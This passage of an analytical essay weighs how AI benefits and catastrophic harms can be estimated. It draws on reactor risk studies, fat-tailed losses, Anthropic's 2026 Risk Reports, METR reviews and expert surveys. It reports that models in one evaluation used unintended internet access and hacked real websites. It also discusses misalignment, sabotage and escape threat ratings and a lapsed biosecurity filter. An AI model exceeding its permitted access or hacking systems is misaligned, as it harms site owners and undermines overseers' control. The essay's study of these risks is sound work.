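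On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. In its policy statement, it also said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, though it supported wider use of the method. Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open while the control panel showed it closed, and the operators, misreading what was happening, let the cooling water drain away.

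Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and the Lewis review had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the Three Mile Island accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Investigators called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to license reactors and set research priorities. The study's list of ways a reactor could fail had proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk, which the commission had been right to disown.

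### Why the curve missed the largest accidents

Whether the total was far wrong is still arguable. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American power companies fund, replied to Lewis that the study's figures were probably pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most, as its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports. By 2012, reactors worldwide had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, fewer than one core should have been damaged. The actual number was between three and five, depending on how one counts the three reactors at Fukushima, which is four to ten times the expected number. But one of the accidents was at Chernobyl, whose Soviet design Rasmussen's team never studied, and so few events are weak evidence either way.

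In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) looked for better evidence in smaller accidents. They plotted how often losses exceeded each size, as on Farmer's graphs, for 99 nuclear incidents that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The reactor studies predicted a thin tail, but the recorded losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. Incidents costing more than $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the studies implied.

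Sornette and colleagues suggest that big accidents are cascades, in which each broken barrier multiplies the damage. Suppose each broken barrier makes the damage ten times larger, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that the next barrier breaks too. The damage then roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 0.7, and its mean is infinite. If that chance is 1 in 20, the exponent is 1.3 and the mean is finite. The dividing line is 1 in 10, so to tell whether the mean is finite, an engineer would need to know quite precisely how well the barriers hold once an accident is under way.

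Safety improvements can make it harder to see that rare disasters dominate the average. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) expanded the database to 174 nuclear accidents. Among those costing at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, and accidents became less frequent. But the tail of the loss distribution grew fatter, with an exponent of about 0.55, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of all recorded damage since 1946. Because ordinary accidents had become rarer and smaller, the industry would naturally think it was getting safer overall.

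### The dismal theorem

Nuclear engineers had accidents to count, but nobody has experienced the climate outcomes that matter most. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied what this means for cost-benefit analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that under three assumptions the expected loss is infinite and the usual calculation breaks down, a result he called a dismal theorem.

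- As people get poorer, an extra dollar becomes more valuable to them, without limit.
- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and there is only limited evidence from which to estimate it.
- Nothing sets a floor under how poor people can become, short of having nothing at all.

The second assumption makes extreme outcomes more likely. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thinks is 90 percent likely to be between 2 and 5 degrees. That leaves a 5 percent chance of more than 5 degrees. A bell curve and a fat-tailed curve can both fit that range, but the chance of more than 10 degrees is below one in a trillion with the bell curve and can exceed 1 percent with the fat-tailed one.

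A small example shows how the other assumptions then produce infinity. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Suppose also that the chance of the first fall is 1 in 100 and the chance of the second is 1 in 10,000, and that both patterns continue at lower levels of consumption. Each level adds 1 to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, because 100 × 1/100 and 10,000 × 1/10,000 both equal 1. The levels never end, so the total is infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything today to leave a little more for the worst possible future. If the chances were instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and kept falling at that rate, the total would be only about 0.11.

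In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution was important. But he found that the theorem's conditions were limited and did not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, criticized the first assumption in 2011. He thought it made little sense for the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit. Once an analyst caps that value, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In 2013, Antony Millner argued that Weitzman could extend the theorem to answer most criticisms, but not criticism of the first assumption. He thought the remaining difficulty was deciding how bad a society should judge a catastrophe to be, a question economists had neglected.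 He added that the usual formulas for social welfare ignore how many people are alive, which he found odd when a catastrophe might kill most of them.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. The criticism does little to weaken one of those ideas, that uncertainty about the tail can easily matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had debated for years.

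### Where to stop counting

The obvious fix is to cap losses, since no loss can be worse than losing everything. The next table shows the earlier AI product, with benefits of 30, when any loss above the cap is counted as equal to the cap.

| Exponent a | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 10:1 | 10:1 | 10:1 | 10:1 |
| 1.1 | 5.0:1 | 3.5:1 | 3.1:1 | 2.7:1 |
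| 1.05 | 4.4:1 | 2.7:1 | 2.2:1 | 1.4:1 |
| 1 | 3.8:1 | 2.0:1 | 1.4:1 | none |
| 0.7 | 1.2:1 | 0.14:1 | 0.02:1 | none |

Every capped ratio is finite, as Pindyck said. At an exponent of 1.5, the cap makes no difference, and a single ratio is a fair summary. At 0.7, the exponent researchers have found for cyber losses, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million changes the product from slightly worthwhile to clearly not worthwhile. The analyst can't use past losses to decide where to put the cap, because hardly any come near it.

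Estimates of the worst possible loss differ a good deal. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. Applying Jones's $10 million a life to all 8 billion people gives $80,000 trillion, 133 times as much. With an exponent of 0.7, using the larger figure instead of Posner's would make the expected harm about four times as big.

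A risk limit handles this better, up to a point. It depends on the chance of exceeding a given loss, which is defined even when the mean loss is infinite. As the exponent falls from 1.1 to 1, the chance of a loss above 1,000 only doubles, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, while the uncapped ratio falls from 2.7:1 to zero. But a limit on enormous losses is, like the ratio, very sensitive to the exponent: the chance of a loss above a billion is 1 in 8 billion at an exponent of 1.1 and 1 in 2 million at 0.7.

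Some decisions don't require the mean either. If one version of a product is less likely than another to cause a loss above any given size, it is safer whatever the values of the exponent and the cap. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. A company could use it to choose between two sets of safeguards that cost the same, but not to decide whether the product is worth releasing.

### Putting a price on an AI catastrophe

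Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, imagines an American official who has to regulate a technology such as AI while experts disagree about whether disaster is possible. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think probabilities for such events mislead people and that we can only tell stories about them. Phillips-Robins replies that an official has to choose something, and any choice implies a probability, just as going to a restaurant during an epidemic implies a view about the chance of infection.

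This reply is right up to a point, but a choice gives too little information to calculate a ratio. Like working backwards from the cost of a safety measure, it shows only the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the spending. The official may believe the reduction is much larger.

Phillips-Robins also rejects the version of the precautionary principle that tells officials to avoid the worst possible outcome. That rule would ban a heart drug likely to save thousands of lives because of a 0.001 percent chance that its trials had missed a serious danger. It also gives no guidance on AI, because AI might destroy humanity, but forgoing it might leave terrible diseases uncured. Officials could apply the principle only to risks above some threshold of probability, but they would then need to estimate the probability, and he thinks they might as well use that estimate in a cost-benefit analysis.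 But an official may be able to show that a risk is above 1 in 10,000 without knowing its average cost, which a cost-benefit analysis needs, and the table of caps suggests that the average is often much harder to estimate.

He proposed changing Circular A-4 so that agencies would calculate the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk, allow for fat tails, and also make a convincing argument in words. Agencies would treat the numbers as a sign of the right direction, not the answer.

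*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list the catastrophes AI might cause, which is a deeper problem than not knowing their probabilities. Drug regulators worried about liver damage know what it looks like and only have to find out how often it happens. An AI catastrophe may be something no one has thought of. The paper's model for dealing with this is terrorism insurance, where the US government has insurers estimate what they would lose in invented attacks. The 2024 instructions specified a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the weight of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

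For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat the exercise. In a simplified mathematical model, Carpenter and colleagues show that this process produces better estimates than relying on past events alone. They also expect it to calm some fears, since writers have to explain each step of a disaster and underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability.

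The method resembles Rasmussen's event trees and has a similar weakness. Lewis and colleagues observed that no such list of scenarios can be complete. Adding scenarios would shrink the unimagined part, but nobody could say how much was left. Underwriters would also have no component failure rates, so their probabilities would probably be less reliable than the reactor study's.

A market price for AI insurance would also be a single figure that leaves out the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity, and that larger catastrophes are almost uninsurable. Suppose the costs of AI incidents follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7, from a minimum of $1 million to a cap of $100 trillion, roughly a year's world output. The average incident would cost about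 $835 million. An insurer that covered each incident up to $20 billion would pay about $63 million of that, or less than 8 percent. The public would bear the rest, which would come from the 1 incident in 1,000 that exceeded the limit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no company can insure against extinction, but suggests that premiums for it could still work as a tax on the risk, giving AI companies a reason to be careful even though the policy could never pay out. Whoever set the premium would face the same choice of exponent and cap.

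### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Critics say that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. By this reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, an official should fund research with a minute chance of preventing it instead of an air-pollution programme that will almost certainly save thousands of lives. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise can justify handing over the wallet.

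The charge is much weaker if the stakes have a finite cap. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If that chance had been 1 in a billion, the expected harm would have been $600,000 on Posner's figure, or $80 million at $10 million a life. An expected harm of $600,000 wouldn't be enough reason to cancel a large accelerator, and even $80 million might not be. Tiny probabilities can dominate everything else only if the stakes have no limit, or if the analyst counts an enormous number of future lives.

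Officials could also ignore any probability below some threshold. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks as zero. But suppose AI companies release 1,000 models, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who ignored probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would count every release as safe, though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 percent.

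Phillips-Robins gives a more abstract reason why the charge is hard to escape. Most people would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives to saving one for certain. They would presumably accept another tiny cut in the odds for a huge increase in lives saved. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of success is below 1 in a million, though each step looked like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final bet has to say which step was a mistake.

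His answer is that extravagant claims deserve less belief. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be true, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. This works only if belief falls faster than the claimed benefit rises. If a claim a thousand times larger is only a hundred times less credible, its expected value is ten times higher and the mugger's argument still succeeds. This is the same power law with belief in place of frequency, so his answer requires an exponent above 1. No data can establish that exponent, so Phillips-Robins is sensible to ask for an argument in words as well, even though it can't settle the matter.

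The charge doesn't fit AI risk as a whole very well. The median researcher in the survey that Jones cites put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, and even a 1 in 1,000 chance is worth taking seriously. The *Reactor Safety Study* put an American's yearly chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 4,000, and people wear seat belts to reduce that risk. The charge fits better when someone defends one small measure, such as a single research grant, by multiplying an untestable reduction in risk by the value of the whole future. It can also apply to AI enthusiasts. A 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would extend everyone's life by the 1,360 years in Bostrom's calculation is worth more than a year of life to each person alive, which would outweigh the harm from a great many hacked hospitals.

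## How well AI's benefits and harms can be estimated

An assessment needs estimates whether it uses a ratio, a list or a limit, and AI companies have begun to publish theirs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February is the company's first under the policy that now requires such reports. It has 74 pages on four threats and about four pages on benefits. Anthropic then concludes in two sentences that the risks are low and that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test".

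### What passed the test

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 | Anthropic's main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible | Its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no consistent dangerous goals |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | The model was far from doing such research alone |
| AI helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Safeguards make misuse and theft harder |
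| AI helps skilled teams make new, worse ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model did not seem able to help them much |

Neither the verdict nor the ratings include a figure. Anthropic writes that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes "simply reason[s] informally". Using the earlier figure of $80,000 trillion for human extinction, the expected harm is $8 trillion if "very low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance, but $80 billion if it means 1 in a million. Most versions of these threats would do less damage than extinction, but the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 100.

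On the benefit side, Anthropic counts only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. It puts extra effort into uses it considers especially valuable, such as life sciences, education and health care. It develops safety practices and makes them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, hoping others will copy them. It also tells governments and the public what its models can do. It argues that all of this works better if it stays among the leading developers. The few figures it gives describe activity. Charities get discounts of 70 to 75 percent, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its links to scientific literature in the previous four weeks.

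The company's test seems too narrow to call "societal", because it weighs only four kinds of catastrophe against one company's public service. Leaving out the benefits of ordinary use is defensible, since users could get most of them from a rival's model. But the test also leaves out ordinary harms such as lost jobs, harm to children and the encouragement of users' delusions, which the company covers only in its other research.

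The most important omission may be Anthropic's effect on its rivals. The company lists several ways it may speed them up. Rivals can train models on Claude's output, which Anthropic's terms forbid, or work out its methods, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Anthropic does not know whether the overall effect is good or bad and calls it a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

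Suppose the rest of the industry poses a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's own models add 0.01 percentage points. If Anthropic's example cuts its rivals' risk by a twentieth, the benefit is 0.25 points. If its presence speeds rivals up and raises their risk by a tenth, the harm is 0.5 points. Both effects are far larger than the 0.01 points, but the 74 pages cover only the 0.01. The benefits also shrink if AI is safer than people fear, since much of what Anthropic counts as a benefit is help in making AI safer.

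Anthropic expects its section on benefits to become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. This is reasonable, because a tiny risk needs only a small benefit to justify it, but it means that the whole conclusion in February depended on the ratings.

### A survey of 16 staff

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the "very low" rating for automated research in May 2026 and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Much of the evidence came from a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no".

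Even 16 genuine "no" answers would have been weak evidence. If one in six of the company's researchers thought the model could do the work, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR had already shown this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers were 19 percent slower with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Better tools may have reversed the slowdown since then, but the misjudgement matters more for a survey, which depends on people's own judgements.

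METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. The company had looked for AI that could fully automate research, but AI might speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that point.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any important field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. Based only on Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the report's conclusion inadequately supported.

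So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that its method for reaching it was sound. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR existed only because people had been using the model for months, and nobody deciding whether to release the model could have had that evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, formerly called the sabotage threat, to "low". A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the details are worse than the rating suggests. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three times they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed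 only when trouble at OpenAI led it to look back through its records.

Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's argument still supported "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios reports that Anthropic said its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The models had improved a lot in the meantime. Mowshowitz estimates that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to the next top model, Mythos Preview, equaled several release cycles of progress.

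Raising a rating because of uncertainty alone is mathematically sound. If someone is sure that a risk is 1 in 100,000, that is also their expected risk. Someone who thinks that figure is 90 percent likely, but allows a 10 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000, has the same best guess but an expected risk of about 1 in 9,200, which is about 11 times as high.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has the form of an expected-value calculation, but with words in place of numbers. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers the probability, the harm that would follow and the share of that harm that its safeguards would fail to stop. It thinks it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly and has escaped detection, and "somewhat likely" that the company would mitigate the catastrophic harm from it. One reader might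 take those phrases to mean 1 in 1,000 and 70 percent, which gives a 1 in 3,300 chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated. Another might take them to mean 1 in 20 and 55 percent, which gives 1 in 44. Both readings fit the wording, but the second gives a probability 75 times as high.

Mowshowitz mainly objects to the list behind the formula. Anthropic names eight ways a misaligned model could do lasting damage, argues that each is unlikely or manageable, and concludes that the overall risk is low. He doubts that ruling out these eight does much to rule out paths nobody has imagined. The Lewis review raised the same doubt about the reactor study's list of accidents. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats, given what had just happened.

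Risk ratings can also be wrong because a safeguard was not in place. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. After finding the gap, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. An analyst who had turned "very low but not negligible" into a probability in February would not have accounted for the safeguards being partly switched off.

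### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR checked the August report twice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method and affirmed that the risk was low.

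The second review was more thorough. In October, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One possible sign, which Mowshowitz had noticed, was that the unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

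Risk can be low even after a warning threshold has been crossed, because a warning should come before the danger. The disagreement still makes it harder to base decisions on thresholds, since two well-informed groups with access to the same models could not agree on whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since February.

Readers can't judge for themselves who is right because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about them.

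Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some facts would help malicious people or competitors, so it is better to show them to independent experts who then publish reasoned conclusions. That is much better than asking the public to trust the company alone. But Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out that auditors normally check claims against a settled method, and there isn't one here. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Good scores on tests of a model's behaviour may only show that training taught it to pass them. If experts are still working out how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, other experts need to see the data to find the mistakes. METR's discovery of the miscounted survey reply is a small example.

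### What experts expect

Asking more people avoids dependence on one company or one reviewer. The MIT survey of 272 specialists used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For each of 24 risks, the specialists divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas of harm such as injury, financial loss and privacy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

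The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. With no new efforts, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With such efforts, it was still above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

The MIT researchers count an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the damage threshold. One very bad hurricane can cost over $100 billion. Readers who take "catastrophe" to mean a million deaths may therefore be looking at estimates that mostly concern events that meet only the damage threshold.

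The probabilities are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they all described the same disaster, it would be 10 percent. The specialists presumably had something in between in mind, but they were asked about each risk separately.

Averages also hide the spread of opinion. If nine experts say 2 percent and a tenth says 90 percent, the average is about 11 percent, which none of them believes. The median is 2 percent. Forecasters have tried to narrow such gaps through debate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median specialist on AI still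 gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

The largest survey of AI researchers, which Jones cites, gives higher figures. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They responded in late 2023, before a great deal of progress in AI. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

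A researcher can sincerely say that AI's benefits outweigh its harms and also believe, without contradiction, that there is a 1 in 20 chance of disaster. Suppose the researcher assigns a 70 percent probability to a good outcome with a benefit of 100, 25 percent to no great change, and 5 percent to a disaster with a harm of 1,000. The expected benefit is 70, the expected harm is 50, and the ratio is 1.4:1. If the harm of the disaster were 1,500 instead, the ratio would fall to 0.9:1, and the same researcher, with the same beliefs about what will happen, would have to say that the harms outweigh the benefits.

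The wording of a question affects the answers a good deal. The surveyed researchers gave a median 5 percent chance that AI advances of any kind would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but a median 10 percent chance that the same outcome would happen because people couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Wording shifted dates even more. The researchers estimated an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116.

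### One percent or thirteen times

Forecasts of AI's benefits vary at least as widely as forecasts of its harms. Daron Acemoglu, whose model with Lensman favoured slow adoption of AI, estimated the gains in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using a method short enough to work through by hand.

1. About 20 percent of the work in the US economy consists of tasks that AI could help with.
2. Using AI would be worth the cost for about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all work.
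3. On those tasks, AI saves about 15 percent of the cost.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a rise in productivity of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

Acemoglu estimated that AI, with some extra investment, would make GDP roughly 1 percent higher after ten years, which is about $300 billion a year for the United States. He warned that even this could overstate the gain in welfare, because GDP also counts spending on harmful new activities, such as designing manipulative algorithms.

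Models of explosive growth assume AI that can do every task. Companies could then turn extra output into extra AI workers, who would produce more output and more ideas, and so on. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and found it plausible that growth would reach about ten times its usual rate if AI could broadly replace human labour. They thought high confidence in this was unwarranted. At that rate, about 30 percent a year, the economy would be almost 14 times its present size after a decade. For the United States, that is about $400 trillion a year of extra output, more than 1,000 times the gain Acemoglu estimates.

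Acemoglu's inputs look low now, because his estimate of cost savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. But if AI could usefully do 40 percent of all work and save half the cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 20 percent over ten years, or about 1.8 percent a year. That would be an extraordinary boom, but still far below 30 percent a year. More generous inputs can't close the gap, because multiplying tasks by savings leaves out any output that feeds back into more AI.

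The main dispute over whether AI could cause explosive growth is about the tasks it can't do. If AI did half of all work instantly and the other half took as long as before, and the economy needed both, output would only double. Explosive growth requires that almost no work stays slow. Economists who doubt it will happen usually think some work will always stay slow, such as physical construction, clinical trials or getting permission.

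Estimates of benefit and harm are also linked, because both depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that can do only a twentieth of all work is unlikely to take over the world, while one that can do everything might cure diseases and might also escape control. An analyst therefore has to base both estimates on the same scenario. The two scenarios below illustrate this with invented numbers.

| Estimates used | Benefits | Harms | Ratio |
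| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest AI for both | 10 | 2 | 5:1 |
| Transformative AI for both | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25:1 |
| Transformative benefits, modest harms | 1,000 | 2 | 500:1 |
| Modest benefits, transformative harms | 10 | 800 | 1:80 |

The last two rows don't describe any possible world, but enthusiasts can get close to the third by combining forecasts of cured diseases with the harms recorded so far. Critics can get close to the fourth by comparing extinction with today's modest productivity figures.

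### Whether to use the probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

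A forecaster's good track record doesn't make such an estimate reliable either. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve often, such as elections, where errors show up quickly. Forecasts of rare disasters hardly ever get such a test, because a period without a disaster is consistent with a wide range of risks. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that those who disagree could examine, and that an expert's hunch doesn't meet this standard. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

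The usual reply, which Phillips-Robins made to Kay and King, is that refusing to estimate a risk also sets a value on it, because any choice implies a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a regulator who allows a product may only have required those who want a restriction to prove the case for it. But placing the burden of proof there is also a value judgement. The EPA lost its 1989 asbestos ban under that kind of burden. If untestable forecasts are too weak to justify restricting AI, then forecasts that it will abolish disease or multiply output by 14 are also too weak to justify imposing a risk on people who object.

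Their criticism is strongest against single figures. A range can still settle some decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion once and removes a thousandth of the extinction risk. At $10 million a life, it would be worth about $12.5 billion to Americans on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and $99 billion on the specialists' 3 percent. Both figures exceed the cost, so the measure is worthwhile on either estimate, provided that it does remove a thousandth of the risk. The range can't settle whether to give up autonomous AI until 2045. On Sytsma's growth figures, that would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of death by between about 1 and 2.4 percentage points, which is more than the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and less than the specialists'. The comparison is loose, because their estimates run to 2100 rather than 2045.

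### Data that would narrow the range

Companies could start by attaching probabilities to their ratings. If "very low" in February had meant a stated probability, for example of discovering within six months that an important safeguard was off, the August report could have been used to score that forecast. If a dozen companies each made 20 such forecasts, the results would soon show whether events they call very unlikely happen one time in 100 or one time in five. Several outside reviewers could also independently rate the same private evidence and publish their ratings, which would show how much the ratings depend on the reviewer without giving rivals anything useful.

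For automated research, METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. Experiments would be better than surveys. Every few months, a company could randomly assign research tasks to people with and without its newest model and measure how long they take. The resulting trend in research speed would be a more direct measure of the danger than staff opinions about whether the model could replace a colleague.

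Economists could remeasure each of Acemoglu's inputs every year. The share of tasks that companies find worth handing to AI is particularly informative, since it would have to approach 100 percent for explosive growth to occur. National productivity figures will take longer to become informative, because a gain of 0.7 percent over a decade is 0.07 percent a year, too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Several years of productivity growth two or three points above normal would rule out the low estimates.

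The estimate of the probability of extinction will be the last to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later checked the short-term predictions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more badly, which is a weak reason to trust their 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk less. It is weak because a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it would kill everyone.

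## Which assessment formats serve which AI decisions

Officials can misread even a careful estimate. The same figures could reach them as a ratio, a table, a coloured chart or a long written argument. Experiments in medicine and climate science have found that the format affects what readers understand, and sometimes what they decide.

### How medicines agencies set out benefits and harms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarises its review of a new drug in a standard table with four rows: the patient's condition, the existing treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. One column gives the evidence and its uncertainties, and the other gives the reviewers' conclusions. The European Medicines Agency uses an "effects table", with a row for each important good or bad effect and columns for its size with the drug, its size with the comparison treatment, and the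 strength of the evidence.

Both agencies then reach a verdict. The European agency usually states in its public summaries that a drug's benefits are greater than its risks, the same kind of one-line claim executives make about AI. But anyone who doubts the agency's claim can look up the rows behind it.

Neither table has a column for how permanent an effect is, though readers can tell that liver failure is more lasting than nausea. Neither shows who bears each effect, because the patient who risks the side effects usually gets the benefit too. Antibiotics are an exception, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Scams and hacks that use AI also harm people other than the user, so an AI version of the table would need that column. Rare disasters are also hard to detect in drug trials. A side effect that kills 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of causing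 no deaths in a trial of 3,000 people. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, which works because they can withdraw them.

A table's usefulness also depends on what its rows measure. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it had a modest effect on tumour growth. A later trial did not show that it helped women live longer, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. Fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence of longer survival.

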